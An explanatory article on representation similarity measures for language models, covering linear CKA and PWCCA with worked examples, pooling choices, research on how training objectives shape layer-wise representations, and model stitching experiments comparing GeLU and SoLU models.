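# Comparing internal representations to understand language models

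## What is compared, and how a similarity score is computed

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make a prediction, it computes many long lists of numbers, and much of the research on such models tries to work out what those numbers encode. One way to do this is to compare the lists. A researcher runs the same texts through two models, or takes two layers of a single model, and computes one number for how much the lists differ. The function that computes this number is called a representation dissimilarity measure. Many such measures instead return a similarity score, which is higher when the lists are more alike.

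Researchers use these scores to test, for example, whether separately trained models develop similar internal organisation, or to find the layer at which two versions of a model begin to differ. The main alternative is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. Unlike a comparison, a probe requires a guess about what to look for. But because a comparison doesn't target a particular property, a low score doesn't show what differs between the two models.

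### From a text to a matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard account of how they compute. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's existing vector, so each token has one running vector through all the layers, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for each possible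 next token.

An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token yields 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

To compare representations, a researcher chooses a set of inputs and a layer, collects one vector per input and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix. Each column then holds one coordinate of the vectors across all inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a model's representation at a layer as this matrix. Two representations are comparable when their rows stand for the same inputs in the same order, and many measures allow the number of columns to differ.

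The inputs can be whole texts or single tokens. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used tokens to compare models of different sizes in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They recorded the residual stream after every layer for a run of 1,024 tokens, which gave a matrix for each layer with one row per token. They then averaged the scores over 1,000 such runs.

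### Choosing the rows

A sentence usually has many tokens, so a matrix with one row per sentence requires a rule for reducing many vectors to one. Researchers call this pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares two common rules. For a text of T tokens with vectors h₁ to h_T, last-token pooling keeps only h_T, while mean pooling takes the average, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T.

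In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole input. For this reason, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes that vector as a kind of summary, and adds that averaging dilutes any signal present in only a few tokens. However, the evidence for using the last token is mixed. In that study, it worked best on one of three classification tasks, while taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens worked best on the other two. In informal trials, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that last-token vectors showed similar patterns to averages but a weaker signal. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that last-token pooling could be unstable in generative models and varied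 between models, whereas averages and maxima gave similar results across model families.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average the representations of all ordinary tokens for each of their 16 models. Some are encoder models, in which a token's representation can reflect the text on both sides of it, so the last position isn't special.

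A weakness of averaging is that it makes similarity scores depend on text length. The vectors of a language model tend to lie in a narrow cone, so they share a common direction. According to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), this makes the cosine similarity of two averages (the cosine of the angle between them) depend on how many tokens went into each, as well as on what the texts mean. The effect matters most when comparing texts in different languages, since the same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English.

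A matrix with one row per token avoids pooling, but it works only if both models cut the text in the same places. Models of one family usually share a tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, but models from different families often don't. One tokenizer may keep "1989" whole where another produces "198" and "9", and from that point on, rows with the same number stand for different pieces of text. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) wrote an aligner for *SharedSAE* to get matching rows from four models with different tokenizers. It steps through all the token sequences in parallel, with a window on each, and extends whichever window covers the least text until all the windows contain the same string. In the example, it would add "9" to the window containing "198", so that both windows contain "1989". The aligner then uses the activation vector of the last token in each window as that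 model's row and drops the vectors of earlier tokens.

### Why raw coordinates do not match

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so subtracting one matrix from the other entry by entry doesn't work as a comparison, even if their rows match and they have the same shape.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing models, proves that a model's internal vectors can be rotated without changing its output. The proof uses any orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation or reflection of the d-dimensional space. It multiplies the model's initial token vectors by Q, then changes the weights of every block so that the block undoes Q on what it reads and applies Q again to what it writes. It undoes Q one last time before the final scores. Only the normalisation between blocks, which divides a vector by its length, could cause a problem, but Q leaves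 length unchanged, so applying it before or after normalising gives the same result. (Some models also subtract the vector's mean at this step, and the proof covers them once the subtraction is folded into the neighbouring weights.) The altered model gives the same output as the original for every input, even though every vector in its residual stream has been multiplied by Q. An entry-by-entry comparison of these vectors would therefore show a difference between two models that behave identically.

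Training from a random start does not make two models use the same axes. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) corrected for such differences between independently trained GPT-2 models by searching for the rotations and reorderings that best line up one model's weights with the other's. After this alignment, they could blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions with little loss of performance.

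The feed-forward block allows less freedom than some other parts of a transformer. Reordering its coordinates, called neurons, doesn't affect the output, but rotating them before the block's nonlinear function would, because that function acts on each coordinate separately. Ferrando and colleagues note that individual neurons are more likely to mean something on their own.

A useful measure should therefore ignore changes that make no difference. A measure is invariant to a kind of change if applying that change to either representation leaves the score the same. Researchers have disagreed about which changes count as harmless. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for ignoring every invertible linear change, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing, because the next linear layer could undo it. Canonical correlation analysis, the basis of the PWCCA score,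 is invariant to all such changes.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised two objections to measures that ignore all invertible linear changes. First, they proved that if the width is at least as large as the number of inputs, and the rows are linearly independent, then some invertible linear change turns any representation into any other, so such a measure must give every representation the same score. This happens easily with language models, for example with 1,024 tokens and a width of 4,096. Second, a measure that ignores stretching loses information about the directions in which activations vary most. These directions matter because gradient descent learns fastest along them, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar ones. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that, among linear changes, a measure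 should ignore only rotation, reflection and overall scale.

### Linear CKA

The measure they proposed, centered kernel alignment or CKA, has become a standard choice. Its linear version takes two representations X and Y of the same inputs. One first centres both matrices by subtracting from each column its own mean, so that every column sums to zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the sum, over all inputs, of the products of one column of Y and one column of X. It is large when the two columns rise and fall together. The numerator is the sum of these entries squared, so it measures how strongly the two representations vary together. The denominator measures how strongly each representation varies together with itself. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and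 1, gives a representation a score of 1 with itself, and makes the score independent of the overall scale of either representation.

The numerator can also be read as a comparison of two tables, which explains why CKA can compare models of different widths. The matrix XXᵀ is a table with one row and one column per input, and each cell holds the dot product of two inputs' vectors, a measure of how similar they are. YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. Multiplying the two tables cell by cell and summing the results gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². Linear CKA thus measures whether inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. The tables have the same size whatever the models' widths, and rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves its table unchanged.

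Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change that measures commonly ignore. Linear CKA ignores four of them.

| Change to the representation | What it preserves among the inputs | Ignored by linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the columns | Distances and angles | Yes |
| Rotation or reflection | Distances and angles | Yes |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | Angles | Yes |
| Adding one fixed vector to every row | Distances | Yes |
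| Any invertible linear change | Neither, in general | No |
| Any invertible linear change plus a fixed vector | Neither, in general | No |

For example, two models might be given four inputs: an English statement, an English question, a French statement and a French question. Model A has one feature, language, with values (−1, −1, 1, 1). Model B has the same feature and a second one, (−1, 1, −1, 1), which separates statements from questions. Each column already sums to zero. The dot product of the language feature with itself is 4, and its dot product with the second feature is 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √(4² + 4²) = √32. The score is 16/(4 × √32), or about 0.71.

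Rotating B's axes by 45 degrees changes its columns to roughly (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41) and (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0), neither of which looks like A's feature any more. The score correctly stays at 0.71.

Stretching a feature, however, does change CKA. Multiplying the language feature in the original B by 3 makes the numerator 12² = 144 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √(36² + 4²), about 36.2, so CKA rises to about 0.99. If the question feature is multiplied by 3 instead, CKA falls to about 0.11. All these versions of B contain the same information, since a later layer could undo the stretching with a single multiplication. CKA rises in the first case because B's table of pairwise products becomes almost a scaled-up copy of A's. B's table has values of 8 or 10 for inputs in the same language and −8 or −10 for inputs in different languages, where A's has 1 and −1. The difference between statements and questions accounts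 only for the small gap between 8 and 10, or between −8 and −10.

High-variance directions dominate CKA. Kornblith and colleagues showed why by rewriting the formula in terms of each representation's principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which its rows spread out most. In this form, CKA adds up how well every direction of one representation matches every direction of the other, weighting each match by the variance along both. A and B can therefore score 0.99 even if A lacks one of B's two features, provided that feature has low variance.

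*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how unevenly variance is spread across coordinates in real models, using 2,048 token vectors per analysis. The largest single coordinate held about 9 percent of the total variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17 percent across models. The top five together held about 19 percent. The largest principal direction must hold at least as much variance as the largest coordinate, and may hold much more. Because the models have thousands of coordinates, these shares are enough for a few directions to account for a large part of the similarity score.

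Kornblith and colleagues regarded the weighting as an advantage, because small directions may be little more than noise. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random start and checked how often each measure paired a layer in one network with the same layer in another. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, and the best canonical correlation measure 15.1 percent. This result did a lot for CKA's reputation, but it comes from convolutional networks, an older design for images. In the same paper, all the measures passed the test on transformers, and a version of canonical correlation did slightly better than linear CKA, so the case for CKA over its rivals is weaker for language models than those percentages suggest.

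The plain formula also tends to give scores that are too high when a representation has more columns than rows. Klabunde and colleagues cite later recommendations to use a corrected estimator, and Brown and colleagues used one.

### Representation and function

CKA measures what Klabunde and colleagues call representational similarity, which concerns activations, rather than functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Models can be similar in one sense but not the other. The rotated model in *SliceGPT* is the mildest case, because any measure that ignores rotation would still match it to the original. In the four-input example, which gives harder cases, A and B can both identify the language perfectly even though their CKA is 0.71. A and the stretched version of B have a CKA of 0.99, but the stretched version can recognise questions perfectly while A can only guess.

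If two models give clearly different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from activations to answers accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and the outputs may be similar only because the inputs were easy. Klabunde and colleagues therefore advise measuring the similarity of both representations and outputs. Model stitching tests directly whether one model can use another's representation. It feeds the output of one model's early layers into the later layers of the other and records how much performance drops.

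### From brains to language models

Comparing tables of likeness became widespread in neuroscience. A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, none of which has an obvious counterpart among the units of a computer model. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which avoids this problem by correlating two tables of pairwise distances among the same stimuli. Image recognition researchers then used the approach to compare artificial networks with each other, and CKA came out of that work.

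Brown and colleagues argued in 2023 that dissimilarity measures were underused in the study of language models. They wrote that the great majority of research on these measures had concentrated on computer vision, while researchers studying language models had mostly relied on probes for particular tasks. They mainly wanted this to change because the features a model learns affect how well it generalises and transfers to new tasks, and scores on even a carefully chosen test set may reveal none of this. Building special test sets to expose such differences is expensive, whereas comparing representations requires only ordinary texts.

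The argument depends on whether differences in the scores track differences that matter, and Brown and colleagues had evidence for it only from fairly small models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Its description of the field is now dated. By 2026, Wu and Khosla described single overall similarity scores as common in comparisons of language models and complained that such scores hide too much.

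There were exceptions well before 2023. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) applied RSA to several language models and to brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The correlations between models and brains were low. Among the models, BERT, an early transformer, was closer to two models of an older recurrent design than to the Universal Sentence Encoder, which was also a transformer. BERT and the two recurrent models had all learned by predicting words, whereas the Universal Sentence Encoder had learned from other tasks. Abnar and colleagues suggested that the training objective might explain this, but they could not isolate its effect with so few models, which also differed in training data and size.

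## How the training objective changes a token's path through the layers

A language model learns by practising a task, such as predicting the next word, which is called its training objective. The models that Abnar and colleagues compared differed in too many ways to isolate the objective's effect. In the same year, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, removed those differences by training one transformer design on the same text for three objectives. They then compared the models layer by layer.

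One objective was translation, in which an encoder reads an English sentence and a decoder writes it in another language. Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder. Another was left-to-right prediction, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current chatbots are built on this objective. The last was masked-word prediction, in which training picks 15 percent of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a blank and a few with a random token. The model has to recover the original tokens.

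All the models had six layers, a width of 512 and the same starting weights. The main results come from training on 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences, though the two prediction models used only the English half. Voita and colleagues repeated the work with other random starts, smaller samples and up to 38 million English-French pairs, and their findings held each time. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the left-to-right model can use only the tokens to the left of each position, while the other two use the whole sentence.

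Voita and colleagues expected the training objective to matter because a token's vector must both help produce the output at its own position and carry information used to compute other tokens' vectors. Information that serves neither purpose can be lost as the vector passes through the layers, and which information is useful depends on the output the model is trained to produce.

### How PWCCA works

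To measure how far layers differed, Voita and colleagues used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, or PWCCA. It builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. CCA takes two centred matrices X and Y with matching rows and looks for one weighted combination of X's columns, Xw, and one of Y's columns, Ys, that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

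ρ₁ = ⟨Xw, Ys⟩ / (‖Xw‖ · ‖Ys‖)

It then finds the next most correlated pair, where each new combination must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same matrix. It repeats this until the narrower matrix has no directions left, producing a list of correlations between 0 and 1 in decreasing order.

The last step is to reduce the list of correlations to one number. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) discarded the directions in which each representation varied least, keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, then ran CCA and averaged the correlations. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The directions that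 settled early remained stable. Morcos and colleagues took the ones that kept drifting to be noise, and objected that a plain average counts them as heavily as the rest.

PWCCA therefore uses a weighted average:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th combination found in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weight αᵢ is large when that combination accounts for much of X's original activity. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a distance. In a test on artificial data, Morcos and colleagues mixed a shared signal with unrelated noise and reduced the number of signal dimensions. The plain average fell sharply, while the weighted one stayed fairly steady.

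A PWCCA score depends on which representation supplies the weights. Suppose that, on the four inputs from the earlier example (an English statement, an English question, a French statement and a French question), model C has a language feature, (−3, −3, 3, 3), and a question feature, (−1, 1, −1, 1). Model D has a language feature, (−1, −1, 1, 1), and a feature for sentence length, (1, −1, −1, 1). CCA first pairs the two language features, which have a correlation of 1. It then pairs the question and length features, which have a correlation of 0, so the plain average of the two correlations is 0.5. In model C, the language direction has a weight of 6 and the question direction a weight of 2, which gives a PWCCA score of 6/8, or 0.75. In model D, both directions have a weight of 2, which gives a score of 0.5.

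An invertible linear change to a representation can change the PWCCA score, although researchers often describe PWCCA as invariant to such changes. The correlations stay the same, because CCA already searches through every linear combination, but the weights can change, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. For example, shrinking C's language feature to the size of D's leaves the correlations at 1 and 0 but lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Two representations still always score 1 if an invertible linear change turns one into the other, because every correlation is then 1.

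Because PWCCA can combine columns freely, it needs many more inputs than dimensions. With too few inputs, CCA can find combinations that match by chance. Voita and colleagues used every token in 5,000 sentences, which gave them more than 100,000 rows for 512 columns, or about 200 rows per column.

There is also direct evidence that PWCCA suits these models. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, it correctly matched 87 to 96 percent of the layers in transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, depending on where in each layer they took the vectors.

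### How far the models differ

Voita and colleagues first compared models at the same layer. Two models trained on different objectives were much further apart than two models trained on the same objective from different random initializations. The distance between the same-objective models serves as a baseline, because a PWCCA distance alone doesn't show whether a gap is large or just the ordinary variation between training runs.

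The translation and masked models' representations were more similar to each other than to the left-to-right model's. Voita and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The first is that both models use the whole sentence. The second is that both focus on the current token, which they must translate or recover, while the left-to-right model predicts the next token at each position. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

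The PWCCA distance between neighbouring layers fell steadily from bottom to top in the translation encoder, but not in the other two models. This fits the idea that those two models first absorb context and then produce an output, but PWCCA measures only how much the vectors change, not what information they gain or lose.

### Losing a token and rebuilding it

For that question, Voita and colleagues estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the token and C is some description of its vector, then

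I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the token beforehand and H(T | C) is what remains once C is known. Computing this requires counting how often each token occurs with each value of C, and lists of 512 decimal numbers almost never repeat. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. The cluster label served as C. If every cluster holds only one kind of token, the label gives the token away. The more the clusters mix tokens, the lower the mutual information.

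In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. Information about the current token fell much less in the translation encoder, presumably because the decoder still needs that information to translate the word. In the masked model, it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called these stages context encoding and token reconstruction. At positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the random token fell through the layers and information about the original rose.

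A single token's vector can regain lost information because attention brings in information from the other tokens in the sentence, though a whole layer can't regain something that the layer below has lost completely, since it has no other source. The token's vector may also have kept the information all along. Clustering picks up only the features that dominate the distances between vectors, so a token's identity might survive in less prominent directions and become prominent again near the top layer.

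Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample of long vectors, and their choice of 10,000 clusters might have shaped the curves. They therefore ran a second test without clusters. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most common. For each word, they collected 1,000 occurrences, plus 9,000 occurrences of other words that a model might confuse with it, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They checked how often a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The results looked very similar to the mutual-information curves.

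Because the two methods agree, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of the clustering or the choice of words. PWCCA, which compares linear relationships instead of raw distances, adds some support because it also shows uneven change in the two prediction models. But the clusters and the nearest neighbours both depend on distance, so their agreement doesn't show whether a token's identity vanishes in the middle layers or only becomes less prominent.

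Voita and colleagues also used the nearest-neighbour test to track other properties. In the left-to-right model, the previous token mattered less as information about the next one formed. They found a similar pattern with grammatical labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases on its left and right. The left-hand part of the label became more important in the lower layers, then less important as information about the right-hand part formed. In the masked model, the importance of neighbouring tokens peaked at the second layer.

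*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a method related to clustering, with codes learned by a neural network, to study an eight-layer left-to-right model. The codes for the most recent stretch of text shared the most information with the final vector that determines the next token.

### Which tokens change and which have influence

Averages over all tokens hide large differences between frequent and rare ones. Voita and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency and measured how far each group's vectors moved between neighbouring layers. In the translation and left-to-right models, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones, although in the left-to-right model the gap faded towards the top layers. In the masked model, however, rebuilding a token's identity in the upper layers seemed to require larger changes for rare tokens than for frequent ones.

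A token's influence was measured by stopping all other tokens from attending to it at one layer and recording how far their vectors moved. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. This difference was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Parts of speech followed a similar pattern. Prepositions and conjunctions, which are mostly common words, changed a lot and had little influence on other tokens.

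Voita and colleagues suspected that masked training discourages a model from relying on any one token too early, because that token may be a blank or a random substitute. They tested this by retraining the translation and left-to-right models with a 10 percent chance of replacing each input token with a random one, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the scores because they changed the training itself. The result also suggests that the extreme influence was a form of overfitting and that neither translation nor left-to-right prediction requires it.

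### Middle and late layers in current models

These models were small even for 2019, and they learned from separate sentences instead of long documents. Voita and colleagues used their findings to explain why masked models made better starting points for other language tasks than left-to-right models did, which puzzled researchers at the time. They argued that the top of a left-to-right model doesn't represent the current token well, because it has lost much of the information about that token, or the future tokens, because it has no access to them.

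Later work supports part of this explanation, but it also shows that simply taking vectors from an earlier layer can avoid the problem. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

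Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a similar split in larger left-to-right models. Simple classifiers worked best on vectors from layers 25 to 75 percent of the way up, while next-token prediction kept improving to the last layer. They measured next-token prediction with the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion step to vectors from earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In several models the sharpest gains came in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) used the same method and found that the correct next token often appears around the middle layers, and later layers raise its probability.

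Skean and colleagues also argued that the training objective drives what happens in the middle layers. For each text, they measured how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions. In the middle layers, the spread narrowed sharply in Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, but stayed wide in BERT, a masked model. It narrowed similarly in an image model that predicts patches in sequence, but not in four other image models. These models differ in more than their objectives, however. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the narrowing to extreme activations on the first token, and it disappeared when they removed those activations. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers discard information about the rest of the text.

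*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) tests the two-jobs explanation more directly. Kim trained a 12-layer left-to-right transformer and used linear probes to recover the previous token from each position's vector. The probe's error stayed low through most of the model, then jumped from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. Kim also built models with separate stacks of layers for the two jobs, one to store context and one to predict. With 12 layers in each stack, probes could still recover the previous token at the top of the storage stack, with an error of 2.03. In the prediction stack, the previous token became harder to recover as the next token became easier to recover.

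This result supports Voita and colleagues' explanation for why the information is lost, since it fades only where the model has to prepare its prediction. But they saw a gradual decline across six layers, whereas Kim's ordinary transformer made the switch almost entirely in the last two layers. Kim's models are small by current standards; the largest has 327 million parameters outside the token embeddings.

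In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the current token at each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both left-to-right models. The probes were very accurate in the early layers and least accurate around the middle. Their accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The dip and recovery look more like the results for the 2019 masked model than those for the 2019 left-to-right model. The reason is hard to determine because the newer models are much larger and a trained probe can use directions that clustering misses.

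Rizwan and colleagues also found that wording still affects a model's representations in layers where tokens are hard to identify. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used mostly the same words but meant something else. The models often placed the original closer to the sentence with shared words than to the paraphrase, most commonly in the same middle layers where the probes did worst. These layers also performed poorly on several kinds of task, and the best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. This conflicts with Skean and colleagues, who found that the best layer is often near the middle. The two studies agree only that the final layer is often not the best choice.

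None of these studies repeats the 2019 design at a modern scale, training the same architecture on the same data with different objectives. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) came closest in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, with LLaDA, a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text across a whole passage and so resembles the older masked models. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at neighbouring layers. LLaDA's vectors barely changed direction in the first 13 layers, with similarities above 0.95, and most of the change came later. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. These figures aren't comparable with the PWCCA distances because cosine similarity, unlike canonical correlation, counts a rotation of all the vectors as a change.

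Goel and colleagues also examined Dream-7B, which began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model. Its layers still followed Qwen2.5's pattern rather than LLaDA's, which suggests that the effects of a model's first objective can persist through later training. The evidence is thin because LLaDA was the only diffusion model of comparable size that the researchers knew had been trained from scratch, and it differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its objective.

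## Joining the halves of two models with different activation functions

Scores such as CKA and PWCCA describe how two sets of vectors relate, but they don't establish whether one model could use the other's vectors. Model stitching tests this directly. A researcher takes the early layers of one model, the sender, and the late layers of another, the receiver, and joins them with a small connecting layer. The stitched model turns an input x into

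G(φ(F(x)))

where F stands for the sender's early layers, φ for the connecting layer and G for the receiver's late layers. F and G stay frozen, so only φ learns. For language models, the usual measure of success is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The stitching penalty is the rise in loss over the receiver's own.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image networks, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) turned it into a general tool for comparison. The connecting layer should have very low capacity so that it aligns the two representations without improving the model. It is usually an affine map, which multiplies each vector by one matrix and adds a fixed vector. A more powerful layer might do part of the task itself, in which case a good result would reveal little about the sender.

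### GeLU and SoLU

Brown and colleagues used stitching to compare language models with different activation functions. The activation function is the nonlinear step that a transformer's feed-forward block applies to the values of its neurons.

Many transformers use GeLU, which is approximately

GeLU(x) = x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so large positive values pass through almost unchanged and large negative values become almost zero. GeLU acts on each neuron separately.

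Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed an alternative, SoLU, to make single neurons easier to interpret. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons that other features also use. SoLU discourages this by making the neurons compete:

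SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction. Neurons with larger values get larger fractions, and the fractions add up to 1. For example, GeLU turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (4, 0.85, 4, 0.85), while SoLU turns them into about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that occupies one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through SoLU nearly unchanged, but a feature spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for 60 percent of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35 percent in GeLU models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

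SoLU on its own made models perform like ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation step after SoLU to rescale the block's activations. With this step, SoLU models had about the same loss as GeLU models. The researchers suspected that the step worked partly by restoring the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk.

### The asymmetry

Two models with equal loss may still represent text differently halfway through. Brown and colleagues looked for such a difference in small models that Neel Nanda had trained, some with three layers and 9.4 million parameters, others with four layers and 13 million. They joined the residual streams of a SoLU and a GeLU model after the same layer, using an affine map with a normalisation step. They trained this connecting layer for 2,000 steps on next-token prediction, using the Pile, a large collection of English text.

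Stitched models with SoLU early layers and GeLU late layers had a higher loss than those with GeLU early layers and SoLU late layers, at every layer Brown and colleagues tested and in both model sizes. They guessed that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, and compared the result to earlier stitches between image models of different widths. They suggested that GeLU representations may contain strictly more information useful for prediction than SoLU representations.

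CKA can't reveal this kind of asymmetry, because swapping the two representations doesn't change the score. In the earlier example with four inputs, model A represents only a text's language, while model B also separates questions from statements. Stitching B into A works perfectly, since the connecting layer can drop the question feature. Stitching A into B can't fully work, because A gives a French question and a French statement the same vector, and no connecting layer can separate them. The CKA score is 0.71 in both directions.

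Part of any penalty may come from imperfect training of the connecting layer. To estimate this part, Brown and colleagues stitched each model to itself, where a connecting layer that copies its input would have no penalty. When stitched to itself, the SoLU model had a lower loss than the GeLU model. Both mixed stitches had a higher loss than either of these controls, so poor training can't explain the whole penalty.

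However, the controls don't show why the results are asymmetric. Suppose imperfect training adds 0.05 to the loss when the receiver is a SoLU model and 0.10 when it is a GeLU model, and the mismatch between the two kinds of model adds 0.20 in either direction. The penalties would be 0.05 for the SoLU self-stitch, 0.10 for the GeLU self-stitch, 0.25 for GeLU into SoLU, and 0.30 for SoLU into GeLU. These invented penalties are in the same order as the real ones, even though neither model in this example holds more information than the other. If the training difficulty depends on the sender instead, the true asymmetry is larger than the measured one.

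The capacity explanation is most plausible for SoLU without the added normalisation, because Elhage and colleagues measured a large drop in performance only in that case. Brown and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for much larger models.

### When a good stitch misleads

A low penalty suggests similar representations only if the connecting layer produces the kind of vectors that the receiver normally sees. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found results that are hard to reconcile with that assumption. They trained 16 small image classifiers, with 10 to 18 layers each, and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of blocks. Stitches reached high accuracy whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, even when the two were far apart, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only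 layers at a similar depth. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed, so the connecting layers weren't simply solving the task themselves.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The sender's late layers may still contain everything the receiver needs, perhaps little more than which of ten classes the image belongs to. Alternatively, the connecting layer may "hack" the receiver with unnatural vectors that happen to produce the right answer. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched vectors were from the receiver's normal ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show whether it was correct.

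Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence of hacking. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers, then stitched the layers within each network to one another. Any reasonable measure should find that a layer is most similar to itself. When the connecting layer was trained on the task loss, as is usual, stitching passed this test for only 64 percent of the layers in the convolutional networks and 24 percent in the transformers. CKA, PWCCA and Orthogonal Procrustes passed it for every layer. The connecting layers had started from a solution that passed the test, so training on the task loss caused the failures.

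Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to recognise vectors unlike that layer's normal ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the stitched vectors from normal ones, although the stitched networks usually remained accurate. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched even clustered random noise into image classifiers.

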